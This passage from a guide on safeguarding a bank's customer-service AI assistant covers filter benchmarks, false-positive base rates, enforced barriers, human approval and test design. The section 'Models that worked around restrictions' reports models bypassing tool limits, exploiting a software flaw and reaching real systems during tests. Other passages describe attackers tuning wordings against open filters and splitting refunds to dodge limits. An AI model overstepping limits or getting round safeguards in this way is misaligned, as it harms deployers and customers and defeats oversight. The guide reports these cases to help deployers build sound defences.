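A filter can score 54% and still judge most individual rules correctly. The first-level policies have 16 rules on average, and a filter that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 52% of cases. The answer key may also contain errors. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and a vote among three models decided which rules each conversation violated. Human experts reviewed only a sample of the labels. They agreed with over 90% of those, and Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed cases. If 2% of the remaining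 labels were wrong, more than a quarter of the 16-rule policies would contain a wrong label, and a perfect filter would be marked wrong on them.

Zhang and colleagues' scoring overstates how well some models would work as filters, because it leaves out cases the models declined to judge. GPT-5.5 declined to judge 7.9% of the cases in the whole-policy test, presumably because the conversations were unpleasant. In use, those messages would remain unfiltered, and the bank's software would need a rule for handling them.

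For a deployer, the most useful result is the rise from 2.0% to 42.3% when gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged dependent rules one at a time. The model can apply a rule and its exceptions fairly often when they are listed together, but it does much worse when it must find them among 29 rules. The bank writes its own policy, so it can group each rule with its exceptions once, in advance, but it must then make a separate call to the filter for every rule. The Singapore handbook similarly recommends tailored instructions for each undesirable behaviour.

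*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look far better. The researchers work at the American bank Capital One and tested their own policy-reading filter, AdaGuard, which has versions built on two small open models. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most violations and most of its alarms are right. On policies from categories it had not seen in training, the better version scored 88.2, compared with 86.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 88.8 for Gemma 4 26B, a much larger general model.

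AdaGuard's test and SafePyramid's can give very different results for the same filter. DynaGuard scored between 79 and 80 on the first and almost nothing on the second. AdaGuard's main test scores filters only on whether they correctly judge that an input violates any of the policies, so a filter that flags a violation for the wrong reason still gets credit. This is closer to what the bank's customers experience, since they are either blocked or not. SafePyramid is more relevant to the bank's records, because an entry that names the wrong rule will mislead whoever investigates later. AdaGuard's test also favours AdaGuard, because the same process generated the training data and the test policies. AdaGuard has not yet been tested on policies from a real service.

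When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, AdaGuard got 90.0 on the easy policies and 63.5 on the hard ones. An overall average hides that difference, which matters for a rule about investment advice because such a rule will produce many hard cases.

Letting a filter reason for longer does not reliably improve its results. In the AdaGuard tests, moving gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised the time per input from 8 seconds to 63 and lowered its average score from 90.5 to 82.0. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 did improve with more reasoning, mostly on new concepts and hardly at all on single rules. The AdaGuard filter decides for each policy whether to reason. By the end of training, about 23% of its reasoned verdicts corrected a mistake it would have made without reasoning, but 17% introduced a mistake. Even 8 seconds is a long wait in a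 customer chat, and filtering both the question and the answer would double it.

### One rule for the bank's assistant

A first draft of the bank's rule might read like this:

> The assistant must not give inappropriate financial advice, unless the customer already holds the product or the information is general.

Compliance staff would understand what the author meant, but a classifier can only use the wording of the rule. "Inappropriate" is undefined, so the model has to decide what counts. "Financial advice" could include a tip on avoiding overdraft fees, which the assistant is supposed to give. The filter has no access to the bank's database, so it cannot check whether the customer already holds the product. The exception is also too wide, because it would allow the assistant to tell a customer to sell everything she owns.

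A better version describes what the filter can observe in the text:

> An answer violates this rule if it recommends that the customer buy, sell, keep or switch an investment, or states that an investment suits the customer. Investments are shares, bonds, funds and cryptocurrencies. Savings accounts are not investments. Read the answer together with the customer's question. For example, "Yes, that would be a sensible step" violates the rule if the customer asked about buying a fund. An answer does not violate the rule if it only explains what a product is, states its published fees, repeats the customer's words or declines to advise.

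The last paragraph addresses a mistake that Zhang and colleagues found even in GPT-5.5. Models matched a keyword but overlooked who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. For example, "I can't tell you whether to buy the bond fund" contains almost every word of a recommendation, though it declines to give one. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often applied an exception after seeing one phrase that seemed to fit it. The bank's rule therefore has no exceptions that depend on the customer's situation, and each clarification is next to the sentence it clarifies.

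The rule applies to answers, not questions, because customers do nothing wrong by asking. Only its first sentence would fit in a Bedrock denied topic, but the bank could use the five sample phrases to cover some of the rest. Whichever filter it uses, the bank has to test the rule on real conversations, because neither SafePyramid nor AdaGuard measured how well any model applies it.

### Running the filter oneself

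A bank can rent all these kinds of filter from a cloud host, or run an open one on its own machines. If it runs the filter itself, the weights stay the same until the bank replaces them, so any change in the filter's behaviour comes from the bank's own settings, software or traffic. The bank can also filter customers' messages without sending them elsewhere, and its engineers can run large numbers of tests without asking permission.

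It also gives the bank the score itself. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a free filter that answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks the word, the model computes a number for each, *z*(safe) and *z*(unsafe), and the filter turns these into a probability:

*p* = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / (exp(*z*(safe)) + exp(*z*(unsafe)))

If the two numbers are equal, *p* is 0.5. The filter blocks the text if *p* is at least the threshold. The deployer can set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the cloud services offer three or four levels. The deployer can also choose a different threshold and different categories for each request, so the bank could be stricter with an anonymous visitor than with its own staff. But *p* is only the model's estimate, and nothing guarantees that 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are unsafe.

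Wang and Li report that OpenGuardrails outscored every other filter they compared on English answers, with an average F1 of 88.5 against 80.5 for the runner-up. Most of that lead comes from one of the four test sets, where it scored 95.4 and no other filter scored above 71. Without that set, the lead shrinks to about two points. When a filter's makers publish a comparison, a deployer should check whether one test set accounts for most of the lead.

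An organisation that runs an open filter itself has to pay for hardware, maintain the system and take responsibility for outages. Speed varies widely between filters. OpenGuardrails handled 95% of requests within 0.28 seconds, while gpt-oss-safeguard took 8 seconds on different equipment. Using an open filter also creates a security risk, because an attacker can download the same filter and privately test thousands of wordings while seeing how each one scores. A bank's policy and threshold remain secret, but someone who wants investment advice from its chatbot can guess roughly what the policy forbids.

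### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The filter blocks 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. That is 900 forbidden requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the blocked requests are forbidden. The share is this low because there are 999 legitimate requests for every forbidden one.

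Test scores conceal this. On a test set with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 legitimate requests, the same filter would wrongly block 10 requests and have an F1 of 94. On the bank's traffic, its F1 would be 15, because a much smaller share of the requests is forbidden. The bank therefore cannot use a published F1 to predict how often its customers will run into a false positive, unless the test set contains the same share of forbidden requests as its traffic.

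Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the filter described above. The other two rows show a more lenient and a stricter setting, using invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Forbidden requests caught | Forbidden requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 700 | 300 | 999 (0.1%) | 41% |
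| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 (1%) | 8% |
| Strict | 970 | 30 | 49,950 (5%) | 2% |

When the bank moves its filter from lenient to middle, it catches 200 more forbidden requests and blocks 8,991 more legitimate ones, or about 45 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict blocks 571 more legitimate requests for each extra catch. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed request does compared with a wrongly blocked one. Blocking 571 legitimate requests to prevent one miss is too much if the miss means that a customer receives a careless remark about a bond fund, but it may be justified if the miss means that a customer sees someone else's account.

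The bank can also reduce the harm a false positive does to customers. If the customer is passed to a member of staff instead of being told "I can't help with that", they lose only a few minutes. The Singapore handbook lists several milder responses to a failed check, such as generating the answer again or adding a qualification. These work well for the output filter, because the customer may never notice that the first answer failed.

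### Combining two filters

A second filter can catch forbidden requests that the first one misses. Suppose each filter misses 10% of forbidden requests, and the assistant answers only if both let the request through. If their errors are independent, the second filter catches 90% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. Of the 1,000 forbidden requests in the example, 10 get through instead of 100.

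Independence is a strong assumption. If both filters fail on exactly the same requests, together they still miss 10% and the second adds nothing. If the second filter misses half of what got past the first, they miss 5%. SafePyramid gives some reason to expect overlap, since models from ten companies all did worse as the policies became more complicated. That does not prove that they failed on the same conversations, but two language models that both react to keywords will probably misjudge the same sentences. An attacker who searches for wording that gets past both filters increases the overlap.

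False positives also accumulate when filters are combined. If two filters each block 1% of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, together they block 1.99%, or about 19,880 requests in the example. They also stop 990 forbidden requests, so fewer than 5% of the requests they block are actually forbidden. If both filters make the same mistakes, the combined false positive rate stays at 1%, and it can never be lower than the rate of the worse filter.

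The bank could instead block a request only if both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this blocks 810 forbidden requests and about 100 legitimate ones, so 89% of the blocks are correct. However, the share of forbidden requests missed almost doubles, to 19%, so this suits rules where a miss does little harm.

A second filter helps most when it works differently from the first. A lookup of account numbers or a limit on which records the assistant can open does not share the weaknesses of a language model. The bank can measure how much two filters' weaknesses overlap by giving both the same forbidden requests and counting how many get past both.

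### When a perfect filter is possible

Using better filters, or more of them, reduces errors, but whether filters could ever eliminate errors depends on the policy. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any finite text, and a filter that is a computer program and always reaches a verdict. They prove that a filter of this kind can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program can determine, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it.

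If a program can decide whether any given text is forbidden, it can serve as a perfect filter. Conversely, a perfect filter can be used to decide whether a text is forbidden, by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the text and then checking whether the filter blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter must make infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections that would make it perfect.

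A simple program can check a text against a list of banned phrases in one pass. A policy that forbids programs that would do harm when run is undecidable, meaning that no filter can apply it correctly to every program. A program can be written to do harm only if some calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a calculation will finish.

The theorem implies less for the bank than its title suggests. The assistant's answers have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a perfect filter could in principle be an extremely long list. The theorem also sets no minimum average error, so a vendor cannot use it to justify a filter that misses 10% of investment advice. For any given pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything else, although no general method can build one for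 every policy. Amer and colleagues also point out that their result about harmful messages concerns an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, and is not a theorem about persuading people.

A low average error does not protect the bank from attackers either. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attempts succeed and each success costs the bank $1,000, the bank can expect to lose at least $50,000 per million requests, however well the filter handles everyone else.

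Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy about meaning state which errors are acceptable, how often, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. The bank cannot show that it has kept a promise such as "The assistant never gives investment advice." It could instead require that, in ordinary traffic, the assistant recommends an investment in at most 2% of the conversations in which a customer asks for a recommendation, and that the filter blocks at most 0.5% of all other conversations. It could set a separate limit for deliberate attacks. The $50 refund limit needs no such tolerance because the bank's own software can enforce it exactly.

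## Limits on data, tools and actions

The software that enforces the bank's $50 refund limit only compares two numbers, whereas a filter has to interpret text. Limits on which records the assistant can open or which tools it can use don't depend on wording either, so a customer cannot get past any of these limits by rephrasing a request or arguing. They can still fail because of a programming error or a way around them that nobody anticipated.

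### Instructions and barriers

The bank could also write "Never refund more than $50" in the system prompt. The model will usually follow this instruction, but a persistent customer, a command hidden in a document or a new version of the model could lead to a larger refund. A barrier, by contrast, is a limit that the bank's software, database or network enforces regardless of what the model writes. An engineer can check whether a limit is a barrier by assuming that the model produces the worst possible output at every step and seeing whether the limit still holds.

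Some limits don't reliably restrict the model because the model can satisfy their conditions itself. Suppose a refund tool has a "manager approved" field, and the software pays larger refunds whenever the model enters "yes". The model could do so by mistake or because a customer claimed to have a manager's permission. To enforce the limit, the software has to get the approval from the manager's own login.

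*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models that recommend actions in industrial plants. Its framework can reduce a model's authority during an episode, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but output stating that the model needs more authority cannot increase it.

The instruction is still worth writing because it lets the model tell a customer straight away that an $80 refund needs a member of staff, instead of promising money it can't deliver.

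### Models that worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows why a deployer should not rely on a model to stop when it meets a restriction. Instead of stopping, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used outside services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

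The cases arose in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so hostile customers did not cause them. But a deployer cannot calculate from the report's examples how often its own assistant would behave this way. An assistant with a few narrow tools also has far fewer ways around a restriction than a model with web access.

The fetching tool is the most useful example for a deployer because Claude found a way around its limits even though they were outside the model. The bank's refund limit has a similar weakness. If the software checks only the size of each refund, the assistant can pay a customer $80 as two refunds of $40.

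A barrier can also be missing altogether. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to run offline. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but nothing blocked that access.

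*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. Anthropic chose to restrict access even though it can retrain its models, which no deployer can do.

### Where the bank enforces each limit

The settings in this table are examples for the bank's assistant.

| Limit | Where the bank enforces it | Setting | What can still go wrong |
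|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Account database | Read the logged-in customer's records; change nothing | The assistant misreads a record |
| Permitted tools | Software that carries out tool calls | Account lookup, refund, handover to staff | The assistant misuses a permitted tool |
| Spending and rate limits | Refund service | $50 per refund, $2,000 a day | Wrong refunds below the limits |
| Approval by a person | Refund service, after a staff login | Every refund above $50 | Staff approve a bad request |
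| Separated environment | Network | Connections only to the vendor and the services the tools need | Data leaves through a permitted connection |
| Stop | Login system | Staff can withdraw the assistant's access | Harm occurs before anyone acts |

A bank's account lookup tool is safest when it has no field for an account number. The bank's software takes the customer's identity from the login, so the model has no way to request another customer's record. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends a similar limit for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over several steps. Users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. The January version of the framework, which IMDA has since updated to version 1.5, also recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whether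 it acts independently or on behalf of a particular person.

IMDA acknowledges that current login systems work poorly when one agent acts for many people with different permissions, as the bank's assistant does. The bank can work around this by issuing a new credential for each conversation, valid for one customer and for perhaps half an hour.

IMDA advises deployers to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and distinguishes between tools that read data and tools that change something. An agent with few tools can still have broad access. If the bank gave its assistant a web browser logged in to the staff system, that one tool would let it do almost anything an employee can.

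IMDA recommends separated environments particularly for agents that run code. The bank's assistant does not need to run code, so the bank can leave that ability out.

### Rules that act while the system runs

A deployer can write many of these limits as rules with a trigger, a condition and an action. AgentSpec, a specialised language for such rules, has this form. Misra and colleagues describe its parts as triggers, predicates (conditions that are either true or false) and enforcement actions. In plain words, a rule against split refunds would read:

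> **Trigger:** the model requests a refund.
> **Condition:** the customer's refunds today, including this one, total more than $50.
> **Action:** hold the refund and pass the conversation to a member of staff.

Suppose a customer persuades the model to refund $80 in two halves. The model's first tool call, for $40, triggers the rule. The software checks the bank's own ledger for earlier refunds to the customer, finds none and pays. When the model requests the second $40, the total reaches $80, which meets the rule's condition, so the software holds the request. The decision doesn't depend on the model's explanation of why the customer deserves the money.

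The condition has to use facts that the software can look up. A rule that applied "if the customer is vulnerable" would need a classifier to decide who is vulnerable, and the classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes as a text filter. Another system, GuardAgent, translates requests in ordinary language into checks that a computer can run. This saves programming, but somebody at the bank should read the resulting check, because the software will enforce it even if the translation is wrong.

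Engineers used this separation long before language models existed. In a Simplex architecture, an advanced controller that is hard to verify runs a machine only while a simpler, trusted module can keep the machine safe or hand control to a verified backup. A later version works even when engineers cannot see inside the advanced controller. The bank cannot see inside its vendor's model either, and its staff serve as the backup.

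Misra and colleagues add two rules that suit a bank well. The first is that an action that fails any essential check is unacceptable, however well it does on the others, so a correct explanation of a fee cannot make up for a refund to the wrong account. The second is that holding an action or escalating it counts as a valid response, because every correct handover would count as a failure if the bank judged its assistant only by the number of refunds it completed.

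### What the refund limits guarantee

With a limit of $2,000 a day, the bank can calculate the most it could lose through the refund tool before it notices a fault:

loss ≤ $2,000 × days undetected

If the bank discovers the fault after ten days, it has lost at most $20,000. The cause makes no difference. It could be an attacker, a mistake by the model or an update that the vendor never announced, and the bank needs no information from the vendor to establish the figure. The bound does rest on several assumptions:

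- The total covers every way in which the assistant can give money away. If it could also waive fees or issue vouchers, those would have to count.
- All copies of the assistant share one total. Ten copies with separate totals could pay out $20,000 a day.
- The software reserves the money before paying. Otherwise two simultaneous requests for $40 could each find that the day's total was $1,960, and together they would push it to $2,040.
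- The refund service stops paying if it cannot read the total. Azure's text filter does the opposite and lets requests through when it is down.
- Neither the model nor any of its tools can change the limit or the total.

The bank must also count days correctly. If the total resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 11:50 p.m. can cost $4,000 within twenty minutes, because it uses up two daily limits. The bank can count every calendar date on which the fault is active, or apply the limit to any 24-hour period.

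The daily limit speeds up detection only if reaching it sets off an alarm, and small daily losses might never reach it. If the assistant wrongly refunds $300 a day and legitimate refunds come to $1,200, the total stays well below the $2,000 limit, and the bank loses $109,500 in a year. To find such losses, staff would have to check a sample of paid refunds against the fees customers were actually charged.

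A strict limit can also delay honest customers, who must wait for a member of staff once somebody has used up the day's $2,000. The $50 daily limit per customer makes such an attack harder, because an attacker would need at least 40 accounts to use up the total.

The bound covers only money paid out as refunds. It leaves out bad investment advice, answers that reveal another customer's data, refunds wrongly refused and the cost of handling complaints. A limit on refunds would not have prevented the false answer that Air Canada had to pay for.

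### Approval by a person

A deployer can require a person's approval where a fixed limit would be too crude. IMDA suggests approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever users want it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, includes human-in-the-loop controls in its framework for bank examiners.

IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, but it also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. That suits the bank better than having staff approve every refund, because a wrong $35 refund does little damage and the bank can often correct it in the customer's account.

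How carefully a reviewer can check approval requests depends largely on how many there are, so requiring more approvals can make the important ones less reliable. If an AI assistant makes 2,000 tool calls a day and one employee has to approve them all in an eight-hour shift, the employee has about 14 seconds for each. If only refunds above $50 need approval and there are 40 of them a day, the employee has 12 minutes for each.

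It is harder to stop reviewers from approving requests out of habit. If 99 of every 100 requests are fine, an employee who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time and clears the queue fastest. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. It recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and keeping requests short and clear instead of attaching long logs.

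Short requests carry their own risk if the model writes them. A reviewer who sees only "Customer was charged twice, refund $80" is relying on the model's account of the action under review. The bank's software should show the actual charges from the ledger next to the request.

IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight. The bank can test its reviewers by adding to the queue each week ten invented requests that break its rules, such as a refund for a fee the customer never paid, and counting how many the reviewers reject. The refund service must block payment if a reviewer approves one of these requests.

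If the reviewers have rejected 30 of 40 planted errors after four weeks, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Even 40 out of 40 would not prove that the reviewers catch every error, since reviewers who miss 7% of errors would get that result about one time in twenty.

The bank also has to count how many legitimate requests the reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should make the planted errors as subtle as real ones and avoid planting too many. Reviewers who see errors more often than usual may become more alert, and the measured catch rate would overstate their usual performance. Comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift would show whether tiredness affects them.

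If the catch rate is low, telling staff to concentrate harder will probably achieve little. The bank could send them fewer requests or show them better information. It could also set a fixed maximum for refunds that staff can approve in this queue, which would limit the loss from a careless approval.

### Stopping the assistant

To stop the assistant reliably, the bank withdraws its credentials so that the database and the refund service reject its requests. A message telling the model to stop is less reliable, because the model may not follow it. The bank also has to cancel refunds that are approved but not yet paid. If each tool has separate credentials, staff can switch off refunds while the assistant continues to answer questions about opening hours.

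IMDA recommends alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for repeated failed tool calls, so that someone notices the problem. Given how Claude behaved on real websites, the bank could go further and automatically end any conversation after, say, five rejected calls. A model that keeps trying after a rejection may be searching for a way around it.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, covers shutting down undesired activity, keeping evidence, and checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to deployers. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes an action that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The bank will rarely know in the first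 hour whether either of them did, so its staff should be allowed to stop the assistant before the cause is known.

### The status of official guidance

Singapore is still developing its guidance. In October 2026 a minister announced that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later, Chee reported on a starter kit that checks, among other things, which tools an agent used and which data it accessed (*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). Singapore's financial regulator has separately proposed safeguards for agents in financial services.

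The US standards institute NIST offers much less on agents so far. It maintains a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing "overlays" that select and adapt those controls for particular uses. It plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. The project is called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*; NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order. By that date it had published only a concept paper and a discussion draft, and the draft was about predictive AI (NIST, 2026).

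A bank can already apply the general catalogue, which includes a control on least privilege (giving software no more access than its task requires). But if a supplier advertises an agent that "complies with the NIST overlays", the bank should ask which document the supplier means, since NIST had not yet released an overlay for agents.

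## How to test safeguards without relying on the vendor

Filters, system prompts and trained refusals work on some wordings and fail on others, unlike the bank's refund limit. The bank can measure how often they fail by sending many messages and counting the failures, which requires only ordinary access to the model. It first turns its policy into statements that someone can check. It then collects test cases, runs them through the whole system, grades the results, estimates the error rates and decides whether to release.

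### Turning a policy into checkable statements

A testable requirement describes a situation, what the assistant should do in it, and what evidence would show whether it did. "The assistant must treat customers responsibly" is too vague to test, because two people could read the same answer and disagree about whether it passes.

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If a customer asks whether to buy, sell, keep or switch an investment, the assistant makes no recommendation | The question and the answer |
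| No answer contains another customer's account number | The answer and the bank's records |
| Without staff approval, the assistant refunds a customer at most $50 a day | The refund ledger |
| If a customer asks about a published fee, the assistant states it correctly | The answer and the fee list |

The last statement is there because an assistant that refused every request would satisfy the other three.

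Writing the statements exposes decisions that the policy left open. The customer who asks about a $35 fee and a bond fund in one message has made one request the assistant should handle and one it should decline. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep each of its assistants to its intended job. In testing, the filter blocked 92.2% of mixed messages like this one. The same results give a false positive rate of 3.6% for the whole test if blocking these messages is correct, and 17.1% if the filter should have let them through. The bank would probably want the assistant to explain the fee and decline to discuss the fund, so its answer key needs a third option besides blocking or allowing the whole message.

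### Three pools of test cases

Pal and colleagues test each new version of their filter's policy on three pools of cases. The first contains clear cases that any acceptable version must get right, such as a customer asking when a branch opens. The second contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the third is a sample of real traffic. A new version has to meet the thresholds in all three pools, so a good result on ordinary traffic can't make up for a bad one on attacks.

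The bank needs the sample of real traffic to estimate how often ordinary customers will run into a false positive, but that sample will contain few forbidden requests. If customers ask for investment advice in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about three such requests. The bank therefore has to collect conversations with forbidden requests separately and report their failure rate separately.

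Once engineers have reworded a filter's policy to make a failed test case pass, that case no longer shows how the filter handles new messages. Pal and colleagues therefore use some cases to find problems and hold back others to check the fixes. They keep near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in the same group, and limit how many cases come from any one source so that one persistent attacker can't dominate the sample.

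A bank without much traffic can write its own test cases. Pal and colleagues built a public test set of 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants, one of them for banking. Some of the hardest cases were requests that suited one assistant, such as a hotel booking, but were sent to another. A general-purpose model given only a short description of each assistant's job caught 57.3% of all out-of-scope messages. It caught 93.5% with a refined list of permitted tasks, but only 14.5% with just a list of forbidden ones. A test set containing only attacks would have hidden most of that difference, because the model caught 87.2% of attacks even with just the list of forbidden tasks.

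If the bank uses a language model to write test cases, it should choose one unrelated to the filter it is testing. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of filters, a small Mistral model at first detected about 97% of harmful messages, far more than any other filter. Another Mistral model had written some of those messages. After an unrelated model paraphrased them, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other filter's rate changed much.

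Privacy rules may forbid the bank's staff to read real conversations. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a partial substitute, in which a separate model reads each message and predicts whether the filter judged it correctly. One filter, Granite Guardian, was right 58% of the time, averaged over 13 public datasets. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples from other datasets, could tell that filter's right decisions from its wrong ones 84% of the time. The gains were smaller for the two other filters and varied sharply between datasets. When the separate model could see only a scrambled fingerprint of the message, it gained about three percentage points at best. Such predictions could show the bank where its filter is likely to be wrong, but they are too uneven to replace a sample graded by people.

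### Running the whole system

A safeguard that works well on its own may fail inside the service. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines prompt-injection filters. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless results that an AI agent's tools returned in one set of tasks and 66.9% in another. It would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks in the first set, because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. The bank's assistant reads an account record whenever a customer asks about a fee, so a test using only customers' messages would miss this problem.

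The bank should therefore test with the system prompt, filter settings and tools it will use in the live service, but with invented customers and a copy of the ledger so that no real money moves. It should also run each case several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeated runs show how consistent the answers are, but they don't count as additional cases.

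A good result for the whole system doesn't show which safeguard produced it. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 forbidden requests. The vendor's classifiers block 300, the model refuses 600, the bank's output filter catches 95 of the remaining 100 answers, and five get through. The system fails on 0.5% of requests, but the bank's own filter misses 5% of what reaches it. If the vendor removed its safeguards and the filter's rate stayed the same, 50 requests would get through.

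The bank can test its filter by sending texts directly to it. The model will seldom produce bad answers, so the bank has to get them elsewhere. Waibl and colleagues used a model without the usual safety restrictions to write 1,000 harmful answers. The bank's staff could write a few hundred pieces of bad investment advice themselves.

### Grading the answers

Software can check a refund limit by adding up the ledger, but a person or a language model has to read investment advice to grade it. A model can grade thousands of answers in an hour, but it makes mistakes. Pal and colleagues give their grading model the rules and the conversation but not the filter's decision, so that the decision can't influence it. Where the grader and the filter disagree, a separate review determines which was right. The review also covers a sample of cases where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

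The bank can correct its estimate for the grader's mistakes if it knows how often they occur. People first grade a few hundred answers, and the bank compares their verdicts with the model's. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The grader's flags come from two sources, real failures and acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged:

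observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for evaluations that use language models as graders.

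If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of the assistant's answers, the estimated true failure rate is 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Of 1,000 answers, about 34 are real failures, and the grader catches 31 of them. It also wrongly flags 29 of the 966 acceptable answers, so almost half of its 60 flags are mistakes.

When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the grader wrongly flagged six of 200 answers that people had judged acceptable, its estimated specificity would be 0.97, with a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.99. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 5%. With 60 wrong flags among 2,000 acceptable answers, that range would narrow to between 2.5% and 4.2%, before allowing for the other sources of error. The bank should therefore have people grade many ordinary, acceptable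 answers as well as the suspicious ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting the observed rate for a grader's errors becomes unstable when the grader is poor, meaning that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If both are 0.6, that number is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected estimate. The grader's error rates may also change when the assistant starts using a different model, because the new model's answers may be easier or harder to judge.

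### How many tests are enough

An assistant that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, and it is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 failure in 100 conversations. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

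If one test fails, the bank needs about 4,750 tests in total to support the same claim. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps adding tests until the result looks good will sometimes pass a system it should have rejected.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail such a demanding test. An assistant that leaks data in one conversation in 2,000 leaks half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a leak. At one leak in 10,000 conversations, the chance rises to 74%. This is another reason to enforce the most important rules with access limits, which engineers can check directly.

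If the safeguard fails in some tests, the bank should report an interval. Five failures in 1,000 tests give an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. In a million conversations, that could mean anywhere from 2,000 to 12,000 failures.

The calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the bank writes 300 questions and rewords each ten times, it has 3,000 messages. But if the ten versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the bank learns little more than it would from 300 tests, and the upper bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Waibl and colleagues widened their intervals for detected attacks for this reason. They note that one of their intervals for false positives is still too narrow, because all the harmless prompts in one dataset were built around a single sentence.

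These figures hold only for traffic like the sample. If the bank tests in English in March, it learns little about customers who write in Tamil or about the questions that arrive when interest rates change in June. It also has to repeat the tests after an update.

### Deciding whether to release

The bank should set its pass marks before it sees the results, and compare them with the upper end of the interval instead of the estimate. Under the bank's 2% limit on investment recommendations, the assistant passes with up to 11 failures in 1,000 conversations where a customer asks for a recommendation. Twelve failures are only 1.2%, but the interval reaches 2.1%. Under the 0.5% limit on blocking other conversations, five blocks in 1,000 are too many. The test would need about 2,300 conversations for the assistant to pass with five blocks.

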